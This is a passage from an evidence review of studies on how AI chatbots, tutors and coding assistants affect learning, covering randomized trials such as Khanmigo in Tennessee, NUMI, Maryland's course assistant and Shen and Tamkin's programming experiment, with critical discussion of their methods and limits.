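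Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a similar pattern without asking anyone about AI. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS. Some ALEKS exercises are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds. Others require reading a graph and moving parts of it on the screen, so there is nothing to paste. If students had simply become faster or less patient, their times on both kinds of exercise should have changed together.

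In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent for high-school pupils, 9 percent for middle-school pupils, and hardly at all for fifth-graders. This pattern is consistent with older pupils probably having freer access to chatbots. No such difference between word and graph problems appeared in supervised placement tests.

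To measure learning, the researchers used placement-test questions that the software adds regardless of how well the student is doing. When students were supervised, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would take a group from 60 percent correct to about 53 percent. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85 percent, presumably because many students had help.

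Rismanchian and colleagues had only 6,698 supervised answers for this estimate, and the plausible range is a fall of between 2 and 44 percent. They also don't know who used AI, so their figure averages users and non-users together. The loss among those who copied is probably larger.

### Giving up sooner

Copying an AI's answers deprives learners of practice, and it may also make work without the AI feel less worthwhile. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone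 three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

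The first row overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the AI could solve three by copying. The AI group therefore kept 185 of its 191 members, while the other group kept only 120 of 163. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest before the AI was available. The difference in solved problems shrank to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, which analyzed 168 people, the AI group did skip more.

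The researchers paid participants the same whatever they answered and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants had little reason to work hard on three more fraction problems after losing the AI. A pupil in an exam has much more reason to try. The test also came straight after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. The experiments do show that people who spend about ten minutes with a chatbot that does what they ask can do worse on the very next problems than people who never had it.

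Most of the AI group in the second experiment (61 percent) said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89 percent for those who had ignored the AI. All three groups had scored about the same on the pretest. The people who asked for hints did about as well as the group that never had AI, just as the Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor did about as well as pupils without AI.

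### Withholding the answer

If the harm comes from copying, the natural remedy is a chatbot that refuses to give answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly chose some AI users and steered them towards doing more of the thinking themselves. Steering raised later test scores in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. These four include the Turkish trial, one in which Hou and colleagues led learners through a structured sequence of prompts, and one in which Kreijkes and colleagues required pupils to take notes.

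The other two experiments are less encouraging. Bassner and colleagues built a tutor that supported students in stages, but its users gained no more knowledge than students with plain ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance on using AI, after which the students pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam. All six experiments compare one way of using AI with another, so even a positive result may only mean that guiding students' use of AI undid some of its harm.

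Some evidence goes against withholding answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that immediate answers with explanations worked better than staged hints. In another experiment, students had 25 minutes to study economics from a textbook. Some could use an AI tutor from the start, and others only after the first ten minutes. The AI raised test scores by 0.23 SD on average, but most of the gain came from students who had it from the start.

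A hint helps only a learner who knows enough to use it. A beginner who has never seen how to clear a bracket may learn more from a worked answer than from a string of questions. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues saw something similar. Students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who got only prompts to reflect on it, and a mixture of the two worked best.

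Learners can still get practice when they are given the answer, if they have to try first. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), 400 adults practised setting up equations and got feedback only after each attempt, so even those whose feedback was just the correct equation had done some of the work themselves.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* used records from a real course and found that students whose assistant left more of the work to them did not reliably do better on three exams taken without AI, after adjusting for their earlier grades and what they had asked. This result adds little, because nearly all the replies gave an explanation or a solution, so few students can have had much experience with other kinds of help.

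### A general chatbot that helped

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, which is the clearest counterexample to the Turkish result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write a 500-word essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use an ordinary ChatGPT account with no teaching instructions. Everyone then took a short test without AI. A week later, the students took an unannounced second test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

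Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test. But more of them admitted to breaking the rules during that test, and excluding students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. On the second test, when no one broke the rules, the AI group scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The AI group's unaided essays were also somewhat better, with similar uncertainty. Contractor and Reyes have reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the gain lasted a week.

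A research assistant read the chat logs to see how students had used ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 61 percent worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9 percent had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. Graders rated the first essays of the students who had it do the work 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. A week later that advantage had gone, and these students scored 0.24 SD lower on a test than students who never had AI. Students who had worked with ChatGPT scored 0.24 SD higher than those who never had AI. But in an experiment this size, 9 percent of the users is fewer than ten people, so the result for that group is very weak evidence.

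Several differences could explain why Middlebury's students gained and Turkey's pupils lost:

- **The task.** Turkish pupils were practising a procedure, and someone who copies the solution has skipped the whole exercise. Middlebury's students had to understand new facts and ideas. Even a student who let ChatGPT draft some paragraphs still had reading to do, and could ask about whatever she didn't follow.
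- **The time.** Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the topic, and those with AI moved some of that time from writing to reading and searching. Chinese pupils who finished their homework early could leave their desks.
- **The reward.** Middlebury's students earned a lottery ticket, with prizes of $100, for each correct test answer. Homework mostly rewards a completed sheet, and the participants in the fractions experiments earned nothing by being right.
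- **The people.** Middlebury is a selective college where most students already used AI. Teenagers may find it harder to resist copying. Ability alone can't be the explanation, though, because the strongest Chinese pupils lost the most.

Barcaui (2025), whose trial Fan also reports, gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. No trial has changed the task, the time, the reward and the learners one at a time, so how much each one matters is a judgement.

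The same caution applies to the idea that asking for explanations protects learning. Fan points out that one pupil can click through hints without thinking while another checks every line of a full solution. In most studies people also chose how to use the tool, including the Middlebury students who asked for explanations, the fraction-solvers who asked for hints, the Chinese pupils who took their time, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who had an assistant explain the code it wrote. Where researchers checked, these people had started out no more skilled than the others, but they may have been more curious or patient. Franco and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of behaviour by giving written guidance to randomly chosen students. Those students pasted less, but their exam scores did not rise.

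## Whether learners use the tutor, in class and alone

Pupils rarely need encouragement to use a chatbot that does their homework, but many find a tutor that answers questions with more questions less appealing and don't use it. Safeguards against copying therefore solve only part of the problem, because a tutor can't help pupils who don't use it.

### The 5 percent problem

Educational software had this problem long before language models. In a 2024 essay, Laurence Holt of the XQ Institute called it "the 5 percent problem". He looked mainly at online maths programmes and argued that their reported results often applied only to the 5 percent or so of pupils who used them as intended. According to *The 50 Percent Problem* (Riley, 2026), Holt thought the other 95 percent gained little or nothing.

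If only 5 pupils in every 100 use a programme as recommended and gain 0.30 SD each, the average effect of offering it is 0.015 SD, too little for almost any trial to detect. The 0.30 SD may also be an overestimate, because pupils who voluntarily put in the recommended time every week might have improved anyway.

Barshay reports that during the 2025–26 school year, about 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that they could use by typing, drawing or talking. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so those who used it more may have scored higher because they were keener.

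Half the pupils reached two problems a week on Goblins, an unusually high share for such software. But only 6 percent used it for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation, so by that measure the 5 percent problem remained. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied Goblins, suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Teachers may have mattered too, since they chose which problems to set and for whom.

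### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free video lessons and exercises, launched the AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo appears beside the exercises and responds with hints and questions about the current problem, without giving the answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomized trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from autumn 2024 to spring 2026.

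The schools already ran daily remedial maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for small groups of pupils who were behind. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The software set each pupil's starting point from their latest score on MAP, a maths test the district gives three times a year. The other grades continued with teachers, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, maths software without a conversational tutor.

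The sessions were compulsory, and pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week. Those still attending in the second year practised for 45. The timetable allowed more than two hours, but schools often cancelled or shortened sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences. Half an hour is still roughly what Khan Academy recommends, and the typical pupil hardly uses such software at all when access is purely voluntary.

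Each term, the pupils with Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more than the comparison pupils. Over a school year, the extra gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, 0.08 SD in the second and 0.06 SD for both years combined. The second-year effect is statistically significant, but the combined effect narrowly misses significance. Practice time rose between the years, which could explain the larger second-year effect, but the yearly estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the effect grew.

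These figures understate the benefit to a pupil who attended all year, because Oreopoulos and Low kept every pupil in the analysis, including the roughly 40 percent who had stopped attending by spring 2026. Pupils leave remedial sessions when they catch up, so following only those who stayed would have removed the pupils who had responded best. Adjusting for the pupils who left gives an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of sessions in the second year. That is a medium effect on Kraft's scale, and the licence cost only about $15 per pupil per year.

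The test is a reason for some caution because MAP scores both determined what pupils practised and measured their progress, so the exercises may have fitted this test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low will also report results from Tennessee's state test, which is not linked to the software.

#### How much the AI added

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the researchers compared their result with an earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor. That study, by Eames and colleagues, used differences in practice time between classrooms and found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour on the same test. The gain was 0.0086 SD per hour in classrooms where pupils mastered new skills most efficiently.

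Pupils in the second year of the Tennessee trial practised for 10.8 hours on average. At the two rates without AI, that much practice would bring a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The measured gain was 0.08 SD, so ordinary practice on the website can explain the whole effect. The comparison is rough because the two studies involved different pupils, and the earlier one found smaller gains per hour for weaker pupils like those in Tennessee. The AI could have made up some of that difference, but so could the structure of the supervised sessions.

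Pupils' messages from the second year make it less likely that the AI contributed much. Of 563 pupils, 96 percent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Pupils can fix some mistakes alone, but 17 percent is very low for pupils who were behind in maths.

When pupils did write, they rarely asked about the maths:

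| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Number or short answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Question about maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

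The bare answers in the top row may come from pupils doing as little as possible, or from pupils who are thinking hard but answer briefly because the tutor keeps asking short questions. In the sessions where pupils wrote anything, the median was three messages, so some of them had a real exchange.

Oreopoulos and Low also compared pupils within the Khanmigo group. Those who mastered more skills per week gained more on the test, but among pupils who mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more did not gain more. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this is only a correlation, and a good chat might have helped a pupil master a skill. Still, the evidence fits the researchers' conclusion that pupils learned mainly from well-chosen practice. Khan Academy's leaders have said that for most students the tutor was "a non-event".

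### Getting pupils to ask

On January 29, 2026, partway through the trial's second year, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically shortly after an exercise loaded. Pupils wrote to it no more often than before, so the extra click to open it was evidently not what had held them back. A later redesign, which makes Khanmigo active throughout practice, came too late for the trial.

A pupil who gets a problem wrong can often look at the solution and move on, so talking to a tutor is an extra step. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested whether a stricter rule would make the tutor more useful in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026). They built a practice website called NUMI, which more than 6,000 pupils in Hamilton County used in one maths lesson in late March 2026. About a week later, the pupils took a short test without NUMI.

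When a pupil logged in, the website made three random choices:

- **The tutor.** Some pupils had an AI tutor beside the exercise that avoided giving direct answers. The others had the same videos, problems, feedback and worked solutions without the tutor.
- **The rule for moving on.** Some pupils had to watch at least a minute of the video and then answer three questions in a row correctly. The others could move on after trying one question.
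- **The topic.** Each pupil practised one of two topics, but the test covered both, so the researchers could compare what pupils had practised with what they had not.

The three-in-a-row rule gives pupils a reason to understand their mistakes, because after getting help with one question they still have to solve the next. In the first exercise, the rule added 4.6 questions per pupil and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. But pupils answered only 1.2 of the extra questions correctly, so they also made many more mistakes. On its own, the rule did not clearly improve their scores a week later.

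The AI tutor had almost the opposite effect on practice. Pupils who had it completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent longer on each, but were more often right. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover, especially under the three-in-a-row rule. Part of this better recovery comes from the tutor's help, since it was still available on the next attempt.

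On an unassisted test a week later, among pupils with the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question matching the first exercise they had practised. The tutor made almost no difference on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, as one would expect if the gain came from practice. The gain is small, but it is about as large as the gain from practising the exercise at all.

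The researchers call this result marginally significant, but it deserves more doubt than that phrase suggests. It comes from one test question and from the half of the pupils who had the stricter rule, where the researchers had expected the AI to help most. With several questions and groups to compare, one could show a gain of this size by chance. Unlike the Khanmigo trial, NUMI compared the same website with and without the AI, and it is the best evidence so far that an AI tutor adds something to ordinary practice software. One lesson is too short to show whether the effect would grow.

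#### Adding a person

Schools can also give pupils a human helper. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tried this with an AI reading tutor in two randomized trials in American elementary schools. In one district, 174 pupils used the tutor in after-school programmes, with staff as helpers. In the other, 181 pupils used it during school hours, with middle-school students who were good at English as helpers. In each half-hour session, the helpers, who did not teach reading, talked with a group of two to five pupils for about ten minutes, kept them working on the software for about fifteen, and then reflected with them on how it had gone.

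Pupils in the comparison groups were supposed to use the software alone for the full half-hour, at least twice a week. Nearly half never used it. Including those pupils, average use was 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, far below the 30 minutes that the company behind the software considers necessary. The helpers added 1 minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second. Pupils with helpers also read 71 percent more stories in the first district and 80 percent more in the second, but from such a low base that the gain in the first district was about one extra story every five weeks.

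The children's reading scores did not improve. Over the whole trial, the helpers had added only about 22 minutes of use in one district and 98 in the other, too little to expect an improvement. The trials show that setting aside time for an AI tutor does not guarantee that children will use it, even with an adult or an older pupil there to encourage them. They can't show whether the software teaches reading to children who do use it.

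Robinson and colleagues also found that the pupils in the comparison group who used the tutor were more often high achievers and less often in special education. This pattern would widen the gap between strong and weak readers if the tutor worked.

Susanna Loeb of Stanford University, a co-author of these trials, told LA School Report that the "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low" (*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*). *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that a brief from her centre, based on evaluations of AI tutoring, concluded that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. The same Stanford group produced the trials and the brief, so the brief does not independently confirm the trials. The makers of Amira, an AI reading tutor that several American states have paid for, disagree, citing earlier research in which pupils did well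 when schools used tutoring software properly.

Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped develop the older intelligent tutoring systems, is testing the use of AI models to spot pupils who are drifting off and alert remote human tutors, Barshay reports. The tutors then try to motivate the pupils. Koedinger says this is working better, but paying the tutors uses up part of the saving from AI tutoring.

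### Does an AI assistant displace other study?

Even a tutor that students barely use could lower their grades if it replaces activities they learned more from, such as reading the course notes or asking the lecturer a question.

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all its students. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, sat inside the course website and drew its answers from materials the instructor chose. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomized trial in the autumn of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Jing Liu, who studied Goblins, led the trial, and Jennifer King Rice, the provost who had asked for it, is a co-author. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly assigned the assistant to some instructors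 in each group.

In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 SD and only marginally significant. The abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, the October 2026 working paper on the trial, gives only the larger figure. In the same-course comparison, students with access also had 0.90 SD lower recorded participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes. They viewed fewer pages and were active on fewer days. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

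Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other study. Some of this would be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to check the course page. Skipping quizzes and discussions is more worrying. In a survey, students who had used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they now asked their instructor fewer questions about the course. But students chose whether to use the assistant, so this comparison can't show that it caused the difference.

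#### Bartanen's objections

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education researcher Brendan Bartanen (2026) argued in October that the original paper's main claims were unsupported and perhaps wrong. His main objection is that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those who did used it in just one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses, mainly around exam dates. Few students could therefore have lost much by using it.

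Something other than use of the assistant must account for most of the difference in grades and participation. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and the share using it was also about 15 percent in sections of the same course, the average user's grade must have fallen by about 2.5 SD (the 0.37 SD effect of the offer ÷ 0.15). That would take an average student into the bottom 1 percent of the class. By the same calculation, participation among users would have fallen by 6 SD, which is absurd.

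Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. It gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. The researchers agree that their results concern the assistant as Maryland set it up, not AI tutoring with more guidance.

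*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to AI in schools, reports that grades fell even among students who never used the assistant. According to the article, the assistant's presence may have made AI seem more expected or acceptable in the course and so changed how everyone worked. Students also had ChatGPT and other private tools, and the university's website doesn't record use of these tools. If introducing an official assistant led students to use them more, the whole class might well have learned less, including students who never used the assistant.

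This could have happened, but it needs evidence that students in those classes used other AI tools more than students in the comparison classes did. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. There were only thirty instructors, and fewer still taught sections of the same course. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and in how many quizzes and discussions they put on the course website. Random assignment evens out such differences over hundreds of instructors, but with so few, a few strict graders on one side can change the result substantially. The best safeguard is to compare each class with earlier classes by the same instructor, as Li and colleagues did in the 19-university trial, where students with tools designed by their instructors did better in exams.

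Bartanen's arithmetic shows that the assistant's users can't account for a loss this large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller harm. The result for first-generation students is even less reliable, because it splits an already doubtful estimate among smaller groups. The data on who used the assistant are much more reliable. Students with high-school grades in the bottom quarter generally used it more than those with higher grades, and Hispanic students used it more than white students. In the reading trials, by contrast, stronger pupils were the more frequent users. Struggling students may be drawn to an assistant that gives quick answers, while those who already do well may be drawn to a tutor that makes them practise.

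*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Maryland has put the wider launch on hold. "We don't have clear findings from the study," Rice said.

### Learning without a school

People who teach themselves have no timetable, and nobody notices when they stop. Voluntary use of Khan Academy suggests how much this matters. Oreopoulos and Low cite Eames and colleagues' finding that the median American user practises for only a few hours a year. Pupils in the Tennessee trial averaged 10.8 hours in its second year, even though many sessions never took place.

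Income seems to affect who seeks out free help. Oreopoulos and Low also cite 2025 research by Robinson and colleagues, which found that better-off families claim a disproportionate share of educational resources that require signing up. An AI tutor that costs almost nothing removes the price barrier, but a parent still has to hear of it, and a child still needs time, a quiet place and a reason to start. The pupils in the Taipei Python course, who volunteered and often had highly educated parents, fit this pattern.

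Riley argues that general chatbots have no 5 percent problem, because students around the world have taken them up without any encouragement, and cites several surveys. But surveys of how many people use chatbots are weak evidence of self-study, because someone who asked for a recipe or a pupil who copied an essay counts as a user just as much as someone who spent the winter learning statistics. The Anthropic usage records that Fan discusses also don't show who set out to learn something or who kept at it.

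The effect of offering a chatbot also varies by country. In a trial cited by Oreopoulos and colleagues, Nie and colleagues (2024) offered GPT-4 to a random selection of the 5,831 students, from 146 countries, in an online programming course. Overall, students offered the chatbot were less likely to take the exam, a fair measure of persistence in a course that nobody had to finish. But in countries with low scores for income, schooling and life expectancy, students offered it were more likely to take the exam. Students who used the chatbot also seemed to do better in the exam. One possible reason for the difference between countries is that students in poorer ones have fewer other sources of help. High uptake of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone, where pupils used it at school, is consistent with this.

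Even these students were not entirely on their own, because an online course still has a start date, assignments and an exam. Ambitious chess players have trained alone with computers for decades, but rankings and tournaments give them a reason to continue that an adult learning bookkeeping after work doesn't have.

The evidence on adults outside education is much thinner than the evidence on pupils, and it can't show whether poorer or less educated adults take up AI for self-study less often or give up sooner. A trial could find out by offering an AI tutor to randomly chosen adults outside education, recording their income and schooling beforehand, and following them for at least several months. It would then have to test everyone without AI help, including those who had stopped using the tutor early.

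## Learning to program with a coding assistant

Programmers are among the adults whose learning with AI has been studied most closely. They have to learn new tools throughout their careers, and researchers can check their work by running it.

Learning to program means learning at least four things. A programmer has to write instructions in a form the computer accepts. She has to read code, including other people's, and work out what it will do. She has to debug, which means finding and fixing the cause when a program gives the wrong result. She also has to understand the ideas behind her tools. For example, a program that adds up the prices of 100 products from a website will be slow if it waits for each price before asking for the next, so she needs to know that it can send all the requests at once and handle the answers as they arrive.

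A coding assistant can write a whole program on request, so the learner doesn't have to write it herself. She also does much less debugging, because the assistant's code often works the first time and she never makes the mistakes she would have had to fix. She can still read the code and learn the ideas behind it, but she can get a working program without doing either. A coding agent leaves her even less to do, because it also runs the program and repairs it.

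### A new library, with and without an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured what programmers learn when they use an assistant on something new to them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so neither had an obvious interest in finding harm.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks, writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their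 code and write the complete solution. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and told them that a quiz would follow.

The programmers took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Those who had worked with the assistant averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. The difference was 0.74 SD (p = 0.01, meaning that if the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 1 in 100 trials). With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

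Anthropic's summary reports that the AI group scored "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points, which is about 25 percent of the other group's score. The Turkish pupils' 17 percent loss was measured relative to the other group's score, so the two losses are not the same size. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the exact figure is slightly uncertain.

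People with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, and only about a fifth had it write all the code. The assistant did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with it ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a result. Fixing such an error teaches a concept that the quiz tests. Shen and Tamkin think this explains the gap. Their explanation fits the evidence on desirable difficulties, but they did not vary the number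 of errors independently of AI use.

In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent and 25 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings in the second pilot. They then switched to a recruitment website that allowed screen recording and checked the recordings. Online trials without such checks probably understate any difference between people with and without AI.

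### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
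| Asked only about the ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the third row spent the most time and learned the least. They sent between 5 and 15 messages, mostly asking the assistant to find the mistake or confirm that the code was right, so the assistant did the work that teaches debugging.

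The seven participants who asked the assistant only about concepts had to turn its answers into code themselves. They made many errors and fixed them without help, as programmers without AI do. They were still the second-fastest group, so learning did not take them much extra time.

The two people in the last row started by getting code from the assistant, as the full delegators did, but then asked about it until they understood it. A working program can serve as a worked example, and a learner who asks why a line is there has to compare the answer with what she thought the line did. Retyping the code doesn't seem to be a substitute for such questions, since people who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

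These results don't show that asking for explanations improves on learning without AI. Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the 67 percent average for programmers without AI. Even this comparison favors the assistant, because it includes only the better-scoring half of the programmers with AI but everyone without it. Explanations may have prevented a loss, as hints did for the Turkish pupils.

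The programmers also chose how to use the assistant. More experienced people may have asked about ideas because they needed little help with the code, and they may have already known more of the quiz answers. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis can't show that the way people used the assistant caused their scores. With only two to seven people in each row, one unusual score could change a row's average a lot.

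The 52 participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Anthropic nevertheless describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but only four people had coded for three years or less, so the trial provides almost no evidence about beginners. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and the assistant, GPT-4o, was a 2024 model that only answered in a chat window. Other researchers have since run trials with later tests, with less experienced programmers and with agents.

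### Two days and a week later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 students who were taking or had just finished their first university programming course. The students had 30 minutes to solve three C programming problems, using either ChatGPT or Google search without its AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the code, against 69 percent for the search group, and finished in 16 minutes rather than 24. Bergh and Vassar tested the students again 48 hours later.

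Participants then answered ten questions about the code and the ideas in it, without access to the code. The ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the search group 53 percent. Two days later, they scored 39 and 52 percent. Both differences are between 0.7 and 0.8 SD, close to Shen and Tamkin's. The gap stayed about the same, though answering the questions the first time may have helped both groups remember the answers.

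Right after the session, 85 percent of the search group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT group. This gap is unsurprising if the ChatGPT group had not written the line themselves. Some questions measured memory of a particular program more than skill in C, and nobody had to write a new program without help. The result is good evidence that the ChatGPT group absorbed less of the code they handed in, but weaker evidence that they became worse programmers than the search group.

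In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) had 22 students write Python for 20 minutes with another student and 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. Half began with Copilot. The researchers promised a bonus for balancing speed with understanding. About a week later, each student unexpectedly had to solve the same problems alone.

| Average score out of 100 | First session | Alone, a week later |
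|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with another student | 74 | 72 |
| Problems solved with Copilot | 88 | 67 |

Students scored higher for solving more problems and for working faster. With Copilot, they were 14 points ahead in the first session. A week later, they did about 5 points worse on the problems they had solved with Copilot, but the plausible range runs from 17 points worse to 7 points better. Gardella and colleagues also stress that scores fell by 19 points more after Copilot than after work with a human partner. Most of that figure is the 14-point advantage Copilot gave at the start, which doesn't measure how much the students forgot. Only the 5-point difference in the last column measures learning.

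The weaker member of each pair scored about 6 points lower a week after using Copilot, but their results varied so widely that the true effect could be a substantial gain. The stronger members scored 3.4 points lower, and their results varied so little that this small loss came close to statistical significance. The trial is too small to show whether Copilot affects stronger or weaker students more.

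The study compared Copilot with a human partner rather than with working alone, which is how most students do their homework. Students found programming with a partner more work than using Copilot but felt better afterwards. One said they had copied the problem into Copilot's chat without thinking about it, but with a partner they had discussed approaches first.

### People newer to programming

*Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared beginners with more experienced students. The 24 Canadian undergraduates watched a ten-minute video about a technique none of them knew. The technique finds a stretch of a list that meets some condition by moving the two ends of the stretch along the list, which is faster than checking every possible stretch from scratch. The students then had 30 minutes to use the technique in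 a program. Half of each experience group had ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-3.5, and the other half had ordinary websites. Afterwards the students explained their program and how it related to the video, and the researchers graded the explanations.

| Six students in each group | Tests the program passed, out of 500 | Weak grasp of own program | Weak grasp of the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
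| Beginners, ChatGPT | 411 | 4 students | 3 students |
| Beginners, websites | 81 | 1 student | 1 student |
| Intermediates, ChatGPT | 291 | 3 students | 3 students |
| Intermediates, websites | 291 | none | none |

Beginners with ChatGPT wrote far better programs than beginners without it, and better ones than the intermediates, but they did not show a similar gain in understanding. Intermediates who used ChatGPT got no better results than those without it and understood less. The programs of six students who had ChatGPT write the whole solution passed 495 tests on average, compared with 207 for the six who built it piece by piece. Only one of these twelve showed a strong understanding of the program, a beginner who had asked for detailed explanations and read them carefully.

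Groups of six are too small for firm conclusions, and a student who can't explain a program well may still be able to write the next one. But other studies of new programmers have found similar results. In *Efficiency or Understanding?*, novices spent two hours on three problems. Those with ChatGPT completed more of the work, but those without it spent more time breaking problems down and debugging, and improved significantly more on a test afterwards.

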